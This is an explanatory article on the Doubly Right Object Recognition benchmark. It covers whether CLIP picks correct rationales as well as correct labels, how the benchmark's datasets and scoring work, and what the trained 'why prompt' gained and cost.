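# Doubly Right Object Recognition: testing whether a vision model gives the right answer for the right reason

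## Why a correct label is not enough, and how CLIP can be asked for a reason

Doubly right object recognition tests whether a computer vision model gives the right answer for the right reason. A model passes on an image only if it names the right object and also picks a correct rationale, a short phrase for a visible feature that supports the name, such as "webbed feet" for a frog. Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2022) introduced the test in *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They found that CLIP, a model that matches images with sentences, often names the right object but gives a wrong reason. They also found that a small trained add-on, the "why prompt", makes the right reason more likely.

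### Right for the wrong reason

Most tests of image classifiers count only correct labels, so a classifier can score well by using something that tends to appear alongside the object. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately built such a classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore labels a wolf in snow correctly but also mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation because it goes with the label in the training pictures without being part of the object.

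Relying on such a cue does harm when conditions change and the cue no longer appears with the object. *Why Should I Trust You?* measured this in another experiment, using text instead of images. Two classifiers distinguished documents on Christianity from documents on atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out documents from the collection it had trained on. The second scored 88.6% because the researchers had removed many features from its training data that would not carry over to other documents, such as author names and header lines. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on new sources.

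Accuracy misleads people too. The husky researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After they saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small and the classifier is an exaggerated case. Still, one motive for the later work by Mao and colleagues is that rationales can improve users' trust, and here the explanations rightly lowered it. Users need explanations that raise their trust in good models and lower it in bad ones. *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (MIT News, March 2026) describes a more recent technique for explaining vision models that has the same aim,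 with health care and autonomous driving as possible uses.

### How CLIP picks a label

CLIP is the work of Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, a team at the company OpenAI. It consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. The text encoder does the same for a sentence. Both lists have the same length and belong to one shared space, so it makes sense to ask how close a given picture lies to a given sentence. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

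cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

The two encoders trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs. Pairing every image in a step with every text gives more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower it for all the others. CLIP had no list of categories, so it learned about frogs, for example, only from the words that people put beside pictures of them.

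To label a photograph, the user writes one sentence for each category under consideration: "A photo of a frog", "A photo of a cat", and so on. The text encoder computes an embedding for each sentence and the image encoder computes one for the photograph. The label is the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. If probabilities are wanted, a standard formula (the softmax) supplies them:

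p(i) = exp(cos(v, tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ),

where v is the embedding of the image, tᵢ that of sentence i, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the leading sentence. The order of the sentences stays the same.

In this way CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before the category name. This helps because captions on the internet are seldom a single word, and a lone word such as "crane" may mean a bird or a machine.

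This gives one number per sentence, with no indication of which part of the picture produced it. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) recovers some of that information. It groups image patches that have similar embeddings inside CLIP, blocks the network's access to one group at a time, and records how far the similarity to the sentence drops. For one photograph of a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, CLIP gives the correct name but relies on the water around the bird. As in the snow example, the model uses the background, although nobody set CLIP up to do so.

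It is harder to say how often this happens. CounterAnimal, a test set of 45 kinds of animal, separates photographs with usual backgrounds from photographs with unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy fell significantly on the unusual ones, which led CounterAnimal's makers to conclude that CLIP bases its predictions partly on context. Agarwal and colleagues dispute how much of this drop is due to background. They attribute only 6.7% of CLIP's errors on this set to background, and 60.4% to confusion between look-alikes such as jaguar and cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a compatible result. For two of the CLIP models tested, the gap between usual and unusual backgrounds stayed at around 10% and 6% even after researchers applied a method for isolating the object.

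Deliberately changing the background can lower CLIP's accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 different settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. It hardly changed for some categories but fell by more than 50 points for others. Things other than background can also mislead CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than simple linear classifiers, but also catalogued over 220 failure cases, including ambiguous words and lettering inside the image. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that newer vision-language models, which write free-form answers about images, may also rely on the background, even when the object is absent.

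The dispute over CounterAnimal is about wrong labels. If CLIP recognises a water ouzel by the water around it, the answer still counts as correct, so a count of errors misses it. Finding such cases requires examining the correct answers too, so Mao and colleagues needed a way to get a reason out of CLIP.

### Adding "because there is" to the sentence

CLIP cannot write an explanation. It can only rank sentences it is given. Mao and colleagues therefore include a reason in each candidate sentence, using the form "This is a photo of [category] because there is [rationale]". CLIP again chooses the sentence whose embedding is closest to that of the image.

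Suppose the categories are frog and rabbit, and the rationales are webbed feet and long ears. In ordinary labelling, CLIP compares the image with two sentences, one for each animal. Adding the rationales makes four sentences, since either animal can be paired with either feature, and the sentence closest to the image gives both the label and the reason. The encoders and the similarity measure don't change. In one example from Mao and colleagues, CLIP labels a frog correctly but chooses the reason "because there is long ears", which would count as a success if only labels were scored.

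Each half of the chosen sentence can be right or wrong, which gives the four outcomes that the benchmark counts. The text encoder turns the whole sentence into a single embedding, so the choice shows which description fits the image best in CLIP's embedding space. Despite the word "because", it does not show that the named feature led CLIP to the label.

### What earlier methods could and could not check

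When Mao and colleagues wrote, researchers usually explained an image classifier with a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. They object that heatmaps are often imprecise, take expertise to read and "cannot be evaluated". They add that a highlighted region may contain a colour, a texture and a shape, and the map does not show which of them mattered. If a frog's foot is highlighted, for example, the classifier may have used the green skin or the webbing.

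The complaint about evaluation goes too far, because one can test whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. Agarwal and colleagues, following earlier work, score heatmaps with a deletion test. They replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with random noise, about half a percent of the image at a time, and measure how fast the model's accuracy falls. If those pixels are the ones the model uses, accuracy falls quickly. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.18 for their own method on ImageNet and 0.25 for the next best. But a heatmap doesn't provide a statement in words that one could mark right or wrong against the picture.

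Other researchers had produced explanations in words, but people had to write or collect them first. Mao and colleagues point to one collection that covers only birds, with 11,788 images of 200 categories, and another that covers only driving scenes. Extending them to a thousand kinds of object would take a lot of paid labour.

*From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers et al., 2018) had already scored an answer and its reason together. It introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 film scenes. One question asks why a diner is pointing at another diner while a server brings food to their table. The model first picks one of four answers. If it is correct, the model then picks one of four rationales, and it earns credit only when both choices are right. Random guessing would earn credit 6.25% of the time. The best model of 2018 reached 65.1%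 on answers, 67.3% on rationales when given the correct answer, and 44.0% on the joint score. People reached 85.0% on the joint score.

In a test of this type, a model can pick a correct rationale without seeing the image, as one baseline in that work shows. BERT, a language model given only the text, got 35.0% on the joint score. Zellers and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and reused each correct answer as a wrong option for three other questions, so that a model could gain nothing by favouring answers of a certain style. BERT fell to 7.3% when it saw the options without the question, but the question and options together still contained many clues to the correct choices.

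Visual Commonsense Reasoning concerns people and their intentions, and its rationales came from paid crowd workers. For objects, Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, found a cheaper supply. They asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which visual features help to distinguish a given category in a photo. For a hen it might list a beak and feathers. CLIP then compares the image with each feature in turn, in phrases that also contain the category's name, and the score of the category is the average:

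s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over the features d in D(c).

Here x is the image, D(c) is the list of features for category c, and φ(d, x) is how strongly CLIP matches feature d with the image. The predicted category is the one with the highest average. Dividing by the length of the list keeps a category from being chosen just because GPT-3 listed more features for it. With the smallest CLIP model tested, accuracy rose from 58.46% to 62.97% on ImageNet and from 43.84% to 48.94% on satellite images.

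Menon and Vondrick call the result explainable by construction, since you can see which features scored highly. They also wanted people to be able to change the criteria. GPT-3 mostly described the groom at a wedding as wearing a tuxedo, and adding garments such as the dashiki and the kimono to the description made the classifier considerably better at recognising weddings from other cultures. Vondrick's university page describes this line of research as "Perception models that people can audit and reprogram".

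The audit was incomplete, however. GPT-3 described the Vespa scooter as a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian, and listed the taste and smell of jackfruit as features to look for. CLIP ranked two Chow Chow dogs among its ten best matches for the phrase "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". Menon and Vondrick could show such errors but not count them, because the images had no record of which features they displayed. Mao and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, give this as the reason the earlier method could not measure whether CLIP produces the right rationales.

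Teotia, Mao and Vondrick had already made a first attempt at doubly right recognition in a shorter paper, also called *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, which they presented at a 2022 workshop on spurious correlations at the machine learning conference ICML. According to Teotia's *Publications* page, it ranked among the top five papers there. They argued that existing benchmarks cannot separate good reasons from bad ones, because both predict the label in ordinary data. A model that recognises a wolf by the snow around it scores as well as one that uses the wolf itself. Someone therefore has to annotate which reasons are right, so they collected such annotations and trained a model that could use only the annotated attributes to predict the object. They report better generalisation on ObjectNet, a test set that controls for the usual biases in how objects appear in photographs.

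That model computes its label from the attributes alone, so the stated reason is at least part of how the label came about. "Doubly Right Object Recognition" (2023) lacks this guarantee because it tests standard models such as CLIP, which need not use any named attribute to produce a label. The model only has to choose a reason from a list, so the test applies to any model that can match images with sentences, including those already in use.

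## How the benchmark was built and scored, and how CLIP did

A test that asks a model to choose a reason from a list needs the list itself and the right answer for each photograph. Earlier researchers paid people to provide both. Mao and colleagues automated the work by using a language model to write the reasons and a search engine to find photographs that matched them.

### From a category name to a labelled photograph

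Mao and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the visual features that distinguish each category. For frogs, they asked, "What are useful visual features for distinguishing a frog in a photo?" They also supplied the opening words of the answer and a hyphen for GPT-3 to continue from. Menon and Vondrick, who had used almost the same question, explain that the hyphen is usually enough to make GPT-3 answer with a bulleted list, which a program can split into separate features.

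For a bird, GPT-3 listed feathers, a beak, two legs and two wings. For Mars, it listed a red or orange colour, a large round body, dust storms and polar ice caps. GPT-3 was given only the name, so some of the features it listed are optional and others can't be seen. The lists that Menon and Vondrick published include "may have a logo or other design on it" for a buckle, which is true whether or not the buckle has a logo. The benchmark has the same fault. Its rationales include "found in ancient civilizations such as Egypt" and "served as a side dish or appetizer", neither of which can be checked from a photograph.

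A category's typical features may not all be visible in every photo. A frog's webbed feet, for example, may be under water. Mao and colleagues therefore searched Google Images separately for each feature, using three queries. For webbed feet, these would be "frog which has webbed feet", "webbed feet of frog" and "a photo of frog because there is webbed feet". They took the top 50 images, then removed duplicates and incorrect images.

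Each remaining photograph has exactly one category and one rationale, both taken from the search that found it, as Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues (2024) also note in *ECOR*. If the search was for a frog with webbed feet, the annotation omits the frog's bulging eyes even when the photograph shows them.

Mao and colleagues did this for the category names of six well-known image collections. They added a plus sign to each collection's name because they kept only the category names and used new photographs. Food101+ covers dishes, SUN+ covers scenes, and the other four are more general.

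| Dataset | Categories | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 10 | 63 | 2,201 |
| CIFAR-100+ | 100 | 540 | 18,318 |
| Food101+ | 101 | 435 | 15,212 |
| Caltech101+ | 101 | 516 | 16,849 |
| SUN+ | 397 | 2,170 | 75,381 |
| ImageNet+ | 1,000 | 5,810 | 271,016 |

Each category has about four to six rationales, or "descriptions", and each description has 33 to 47 images. Some categories have many more images than others because Mao and colleagues did not correct the imbalance in the search results. The closest earlier collection in their comparison, Animals with Attributes, has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 descriptions. Two other collections have more than 60,000 images each, but Mao and colleagues point out that many of the attributes in them, such as colours, do not explain why an object belongs to its category. GPT-3 did not fully avoid this problem, since "brown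 color" is one of the rationales in CIFAR-10+.

Each dataset is split into 80% training images and 20% test images. CIFAR-10+ has only a little over 400 test photographs, so each one accounts for about a quarter of a percentage point in the results. ImageNet+ has about 54,000.

To check the annotations, Mao and colleagues asked 20 people whether the category and rationale matched each of 200 randomly chosen images, which took each person 20 to 40 minutes. On average they judged 86.2% of the annotations correct, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so some were much stricter than others. That accuracy is respectable for a pipeline with so little human labour, but about one annotation in seven is still wrong, and a model that saw everything correctly would lose points on those images. The participants also judged only the rationale attached to each image and did not look for others in the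 pool that fitted equally well, which matters for the scores.

### Five sentences and a vote

To test a model, Mao and colleagues pair every category with every rationale, including those GPT-3 wrote for other categories. This yields 10 × 63 = 630 candidate sentences for CIFAR-10+ and 5.81 million for ImageNet+. They then keep the five sentences closest to the image. The model's label is the category that appears most often among the five, and its rationale counts as right if the annotated one is among the five. The researchers allow five attempts because one image may show several features that support its category.

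Each test image then has exactly one of four outcomes, which Mao and colleagues abbreviate with the label first and the rationale second. RR means both are right, and the percentage of RR images is the "doubly right" score. RW means the label is right but the rationale is wrong, WR means the label is wrong but the rationale is right, and WW means both are wrong.

Take an invented photograph that came from a search for frogs with webbed feet. The right answers are "frog" and "webbed feet".

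| The five closest sentences (category: rationale) | Vote | "Webbed feet" present? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| frog: smooth skin; frog: webbed feet; frog: bulging eyes; frog: wide mouth; bird: two legs | frog, 4 of 5 | yes | RR |
| frog: smooth skin; frog: long ears; frog: bulging eyes; frog: wide mouth; bird: two legs | frog, 4 of 5 | no | RW |
| bird: webbed feet; bird: beak; bird: two legs; frog: smooth skin; frog: bulging eyes | bird, 3 of 5 | yes | WR |
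| bird: beak; bird: feathers; bird: two legs; frog: smooth skin; cat: whiskers | bird, 3 of 5 | no | WW |

The second row shows how strict the rule can be. The outcome is RW even though smooth skin, bulging eyes and a wide mouth are all features of a frog and the photograph may well show them.

The rule can also be too lenient because, as Mao and colleagues word it, the label and the rationale may come from different sentences. Suppose the five sentences are "frog: long ears", "frog: brown fur", "frog: whiskers", "bird: webbed feet" and "bird: beak". Frog wins the vote by three to two and webbed feet is present, so the outcome is RR, even though no sentence pairs "frog" with webbed feet and every reason given for "frog" is false. A stricter rule that required the right label and rationale in the same sentence could only lower RR, so the published scores are, if anything, too high.

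### What the untrained models scored

Mao and colleagues tested six models as released, without training them on the new data. Five are versions of CLIP, listed here roughly in order of capacity, and the sixth is FLAVA, another model trained on images and text. Category accuracy is RR + RW, the share of images labeled correctly, whatever the rationale. The rationale share is RR / (RR + RW), the share of correct labels that come with the annotated rationale.

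| Model | CIFAR-10+: RR | RW | Rationale share | ImageNet+: RR | RW | Category accuracy | Rationale share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 29.44 | 53.04 | 36% | 0.40 | 28.31 | 28.71 | 1.4% |
| CLIP-Res50 | 30.65 | 50.85 | 38% | 0.61 | 40.42 | 41.03 | 1.5% |
| CLIP-Res101 | 30.41 | 50.61 | 38% | 0.65 | 42.74 | 43.39 | 1.5% |
| CLIP-B/32 | 36.98 | 46.71 | 44% | 0.68 | 42.69 | 43.37 | 1.6% |
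| CLIP-B/16 | 35.28 | 49.63 | 42% | 0.63 | 46.73 | 47.36 | 1.3% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 42.57 | 44.52 | 49% | 0.72 | 50.00 | 50.72 | 1.4% |

With ten categories, the largest CLIP model labels 87% of the images correctly and gives the annotated rationale for about half of those. With a thousand categories, it labels half the images correctly but almost never gives the annotated rationale. An RR of 0.72% is about 390 photographs out of 54,000.

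Mao and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are generally better at retrieving the right rationales. This holds on CIFAR-10+, where the rationale share rises from 38% to 49%. It is misleading on ImageNet+, where RR rises from 0.61% to 0.72% but category accuracy rises in about the same proportion. The rationale share there stays between 1.3% and 1.6% for all five CLIP models, so a correct label from a larger model is no more likely to come with the annotated rationale. On Food101+, the smallest CLIP model has the highest RR, at 6.53%, compared with 5.73% for the largest.

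The published results contain two mistakes. The largest model is called H/14 in the paper's text but L/14 in the results table. L/14 is probably right, because *ECOR* uses that name when it repeats the same baseline figures. For the two smallest CLIP models on Caltech101+, the WR and WW figures are identical to those for Food101+ and the rows do not add up to 100, which looks like a copying error. Neither mistake affects the figures for CIFAR-10+ or ImageNet+.

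CLIP's category accuracy in this test differs from the figure people usually quote. CLIP-B/32 correctly labels 59.16% of the original ImageNet validation images, compared with 43.37% of the images in ImageNet+. The gap has no single explanation. The photographs differ, and the added rationales may also matter, since GPT-3 wrote most of them for objects other than the one in a given photograph.

### Chance and unlabelled features

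Part of the drop from 49% to 1.4% comes from the number of rationales to choose from, which is 63 in CIFAR-10+ and 5,810 in ImageNet+. Five different rationales picked at random would include the annotated one 5/63 = 7.9% of the time on CIFAR-10+ and 5/5,810 = 0.09% of the time on ImageNet+. The next table compares these chance rates with the results for CLIP-L/14. Its last column gives the percentage of images the model misclassified for which the annotated rationale was still among its five, which is WR divided by WR + WW.

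| Dataset | Rationale share (label right) | Five random rationales | Rationale found when label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 48.9% | 7.9% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 9.2% | 0.93% | 25.9% |
| Food101+ | 7.6% | 1.15% | 17.8% |
| Caltech101+ | 8.3% | 0.97% | 21.7% |
| SUN+ | 3.7% | 0.23% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet+ | 1.4% | 0.09% | 8.8% |

CLIP-L/14 beats chance on every dataset. Its score is about 6 times chance on CIFAR-10+ and about 16 times chance on ImageNet+, so it does best relative to chance on the dataset where its raw score is lowest. The raw percentages therefore should not be read as a ranking, and an RR of 42.57% on one dataset and 0.72% on another does not mean that CLIP reasons sixty times better about the first. The ratio to chance is not a fair scale either, because even a perfect score on CIFAR-10+ would be only 12.6 times chance.

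The more serious objection is that CLIP may be marked wrong for picking features that are true of the photograph but missing from its annotation. In *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025) relabelled the images and found about three true rationales per image on average. If CLIP picks each of these as often as it picks the annotated one, accepting any of the three would at most triple the rationale share. On CIFAR-10+, three times 49% is more than 100%, so unlabelled features could account for most of the apparent errors. On ImageNet+, the score stays low after both corrections, since tripling gives about 4% and allowing for the one annotation in seven that is wrong raises that to about 5%.

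A second calculation supports the same conclusion. Rasekh and colleagues say GPT-3's list for a category has about seven features. If CLIP recognised the category and then drew five features at random from its list, the annotated rationale would be among them about 71% of the time. If only three of the five came from that list, the figure would still be 43%. CLIP-L/14 scores 1.4% on ImageNet+, so most of the rationales it picks must come from the lists of other objects.

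Some of these borrowed rationales will still be true, because lists overlap. In one example from Mao and colleagues, CLIP's top three reasons for a volcano are "lush, green vegetation", "lush vegetation" and "dense green canopy". Many volcanoes are green, and two of the three phrases mean nearly the same thing. One of CLIP's reasons for a cat is "brown color", which may simply be correct. Other reasons are clearly false, such as a wading bird for a castle, rows of seats for an ice shelf, and a long, whip-like tail for a mushroom. Mao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often CLIP gives clearly false reasons. To measure that, people would have to judge CLIP's own choices against the photographs, but the user study covered only the annotations.

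The last column of the table shows that on all six datasets, CLIP-L/14 finds the annotated rationale more often when it gets the label wrong than when it gets it right. The difference is small on CIFAR-10+ and rests on about fifty wrongly labelled photographs. On ImageNet+, CLIP-L/14 finds the rationale 8.8% of the time when the label is wrong and 1.4% when it is right. The size of the pool of rationales cannot explain this difference, because both figures come from the same pool. Missing annotations are also an unlikely cause, since they should lower both figures.

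One possible explanation is that the category and the rationale in a sentence compete, because CLIP reduces the whole sentence to one embedding. If the category fits the picture very well, sentences with that category fill the top five almost regardless of the rationale, while a sentence that names the wrong category can still rank highly if its rationale fits very well. The photographs may also contribute. A search for "webbed feet of frog" is likely to return close-ups in which the feet are obvious and the frog is hard to recognise. Mao and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Under either one, a correct label from CLIP without further training does not indicate that the rationale beside it is correct.

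## How the why prompt works and what it changed

CLIP seldom paired a correct label with the annotated rationale, so Mao and colleagues used their new datasets to train a "why prompt", a few extra vectors attached to the image encoder. They kept CLIP's own weights fixed.

### A few vectors beside the picture

The image encoder in the CLIP models they trained is a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in every layer each token takes in information from the others. One further token stands for the whole picture, and its final value supplies the embedding that CLIP compares with sentences. The why prompt makes the sequence of tokens longer:

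[x₁, …, xₘ, P₁, …, Pₖ],

where x₁ to xₘ belong to the image and P₁ to Pₖ are the trained vectors. The image's tokens take in information from the trained vectors too, so the embedding changes although CLIP's weights do not.

The design comes from *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022). A "shallow" prompt adds vectors only at the first layer, while a "deep" prompt supplies new vectors at every layer and discards what the previous layer computed from the old ones. Deep prompts beat retraining the whole model on 20 of 24 recognition tasks, while adding less than 1% to its parameter count. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes methods in which a small network generates different vectors for each picture. The why prompt is simpler and uses the same vectors for every picture.

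Mao and colleagues used three shallow vectors for four of the datasets and 100 for SUN+. For ImageNet+, they used a deep prompt with 30 vectors at each of 12 layers, or 360 in all. Each vector has 768 numbers, so the prompt has 276,480 trained parameters, about 0.3% as many as an encoder with 86 million. Because ImageNet+ is so large, they also used the smaller CLIP-B/32 and trained for 10 passes through the data instead of 100. The ImageNet+ result therefore reflects a weaker model and a shorter training run as well as a harder test.

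Despite its name, the why prompt consists of learned vectors that nobody can read as a sentence, and no question in words enters the encoder. Mao and colleagues describe the vectors as asking which rationales explain the prediction. They compare the why prompt to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user adds an instruction such as "think step-by-step" and a language model writes out its reasoning. CLIP writes no intermediate steps; it still computes one embedding per image and ranks the same candidate sentences. The why prompt also needs training photographs with annotated rationales, about 1,760 for CIFAR-10+ and 217,000 for ImageNet+, while a step-by-step instruction needs no training examples.

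### What the training loss measures

As in CLIP's original training, each photograph's embedding moves towards its own sentence, which now names both the category and the rationale, and away from the sentences of other photographs. The quantity it minimises is

L = −E [ yᵢⱼ log ( exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ) ].

vᵢ is the embedding of image i, computed with the why prompt, and tⱼ is the embedding of sentence j. The label yᵢⱼ is 1 if the image and the sentence come from the same dataset entry and 0 otherwise, so only the true pairs count. The fraction is the same softmax probability that CLIP uses for labelling, with the same constant τ, and E is an average over the pairs.

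In an invented example, a photograph of a frog with webbed feet has a similarity of 0.28 to its true sentence, 0.30 to "frog … smooth skin" and 0.25 to a sentence about a ship. With τ = 0.01, the true sentence gets a probability of 12% and the loss is 2.13. If training moves the image's embedding so that the similarities become 0.31, 0.29 and 0.25, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. A small shift in the embedding can therefore reverse the ranking of the two frog sentences.

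In training, the competing sentences are the true sentences of other photographs, so they pair each category with its own rationales. Mismatches such as "frog … long ears" hardly ever occur, although they make up about nine in ten of the candidate sentences in the CIFAR-10+ test. Most competing sentences also name a different object; on ImageNet+, a sentence picked at random names the same category as the photograph about one time in a thousand. A model can therefore greatly reduce the loss by recognising the object, while telling one frog's visible features from another's reduces it comparatively little.

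### What the scores gained

The next table shows the results before and after training. The category accuracy and the rationale share are calculated from the published RR and RW figures.

| Dataset | RR (%) | Category accuracy (%) | Rationale share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 42.57 → 70.82 | 87.1 → 89.1 | 48.9 → 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100+ | 6.43 → 22.27 | 70.1 → 66.9 | 9.2 → 33.3 |
| Food101+ | 5.73 → 25.25 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 7.6 → 32.8 |
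| Caltech101+ | 5.99 → 23.64 | 72.5 → 76.1 | 8.3 → 31.1 |
| SUN+ | 0.94 → 6.70 | 25.2 → 15.0 | 3.7 → 44.7 |
| ImageNet+ | 0.68 → 3.63 | 43.4 → 25.3 | 1.6 → 14.3 |

RR rises on every dataset, by 28 points on CIFAR-10+ and by 16 to 20 points on the three datasets with about a hundred categories. On ImageNet+, it rises fivefold but stays below 4%.

The examples in Mao and colleagues' paper show the same improvement. The top rationale for a castle changes from a wading bird to a moat, and for a mushroom from a whip-like tail to a ring around the stem. For the volcano, three phrases about greenery are replaced by a cone-shaped mountain, smoke rising from the crater, and lava or ash. Some of the new answers are still odd. The label for one photograph changes from "sushi" to "sashimi", and the reason given is that it is typically made with white rice, fish and vegetables, which describes sushi better.

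Before training, CLIP-L/14 had the strange tendency to find the annotated rationale more often when its label was wrong. After training, it found the rationale more often when its label was right, on all six datasets. On Food101+, for example, it found the rationale 33% of the time when the label was right and 25% when it was wrong. Mao and colleagues conclude that training made labels and rationales more consistent. This reversal is better evidence for that than the rise in WW they cite, because WW fell on four of the six datasets.

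The published tables contain several errors. The trained ImageNet+ row adds up to 58.33 instead of 100, and its WW entry, 25.34, is almost exactly RR + RW, which is the category accuracy. Someone probably entered that figure in the WW column by mistake, in which case WW should be about 67. The row for transfer from ImageNet+ to CIFAR-100+ has the same fault and adds up to 120.64. The row for transfer from CIFAR-100+ to Food101+ repeats three figures from the trained CIFAR-100+ row, and the transfer table gives CLIP's CIFAR-10+ baseline as 42.47 instead of 42.57. These errors don't affect the RR scores of the trained models, and the misplaced entry helps confirm the low category accuracy on ImageNet+.

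### The cost in correct labels

On the two largest datasets, the why prompt made CLIP worse at naming the object. For every 100 photographs in ImageNet+, CLIP gave about three more doubly right answers with the prompt, but 18 fewer correct labels. On SUN+, it gave about six more doubly right answers and ten fewer correct labels. In *ECOR*, Rasekh and colleagues also object that the method "significantly dropped classification accuracy" when CLIP had to supply both a label and a reason.

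Mao and colleagues, however, conclude that the why prompt maintains accuracy, because CLIP-B/32 scores 59.16% without it and 59.20% with it on the original ImageNet validation images. Both results can be true. The figures for the original images probably come from plain sentences that name only the category, and the prompt may leave the ranking of those sentences intact. The loss would then arise only when the candidate sentences include rationales. A user could take the label from the plain sentences and the reason from the longer ones, but the reason might then come from a sentence that names a different object.

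The scores on SUN+ show how this could happen. After training, the annotated rationale appears among the five closest sentences for 30% of the photographs, up from 12%, but in nearly four out of five of those cases the label is wrong. Many scenes share features. GPT-3's list for a yard, for example, includes a fence, grass and trees, which also suit a garden or a park. If the trained embedding lies close to any sentence that mentions a fence, the top five may all mention one but each name a different place, and then the vote does little to identify the place.

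*Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) warns that deep prompts can also disturb a vision-language model's output and make it forget what it had learned, because their vectors start out random at every layer. That could have happened on ImageNet+, but the steady score on the original images is evidence against general forgetting. This problem also cannot explain the result on SUN+, where the prompt was shallow.

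The drop in label accuracy may depend on how the prompt is trained and scored. When Rasekh and colleagues trained the why prompt and tested it on their relabelled photographs in 2025, it correctly named 59.9% of the ImageNet images and 58.1% of the SUN images. However, its RR on ImageNet was only 2.92%, because its rationales were poor. They used different annotations and counted fewer sentences per image, so these figures do not show which change mattered.

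### Transfer to other datasets

Mao and colleagues next trained the prompt on one dataset and tested it on another. The table shows how many points RR gained over untrained CLIP.

| Trained on | CIFAR-10+ | CIFAR-100+ | Food101+ | Caltech101+ | SUN+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100+ | 12.4 | – | 2.6 | 9.1 | – |
| Caltech101+ | 7.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | – | – |
| SUN+ | 6.4 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 7.6 | – |
| ImageNet+ | 1.7 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 12.2 | 1.1 |

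RR rises in all 15 tests, though the largest gain on food is just over three points. Mao and colleagues highlight that a prompt trained on scenes gives better rationales for dishes. In that test, RR rises from 5.73% to 8.94%, but category accuracy falls from 76% to 61%. Category accuracy falls in 11 of the 14 transfer tests with usable figures.

Mao and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to novel categories, but this is only partly right because some of the datasets share categories. The class names in *The CALTECH101 dataset* include beaver, butterfly, chair, crab, crocodile, cup, dolphin, elephant, kangaroo and sunflower, all of which are also in CIFAR-100. ImageNet+ shares "castle" with CIFAR-100 and "binocular" with Caltech-101 (listed in Hugging Face's *Caltech 101*). Every dataset was built by asking GPT-3 the same question and running the same kind of image search, so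 a shared name could bring the same rationales and even the same photographs into both training and testing.

This overlap is unlikely to explain all of the gain. The ten shared names make up about a tenth of Caltech101+. If those categories improved as much as they do with direct training on Caltech101+, they would add about 1.8 points to RR, but training on CIFAR-100+ adds 9.1. Transfer from CIFAR-100+ to CIFAR-10+ is the cleanest test. The two original collections have no class names in common, according to the lists in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, although some are close, such as "truck" and "pickup truck". In this test, the rationale share rises from 49% to 62%, and category accuracy rises slightly. The prompt therefore helps with objects it was not trained on.

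### Reasons for the reasons

A rationale such as "four legs" fits many animals. Mao and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3 which features distinguish a particular part of a particular object, such as a dog's tail, and searched for images of each answer. They collected 10,583 images for the ten CIFAR-10+ categories and trained a second why prompt on 80% of them. An answer now counted as RR only if the category, the rationale and the sub-rationale were all correct.

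Untrained CLIP scored 0.05%, or one photograph out of about 2,100, while the trained model scored 26.19%. The improvement is large, but the extra level of reasons explains little in the published example. The trained model identifies a dog by its tail, legs and ears, then describes the tail as "thin" and "long" and the legs as "furry" and "long". These words don't distinguish a dog's tail and legs from those of many other animals.

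### Knowing the list or seeing the feature

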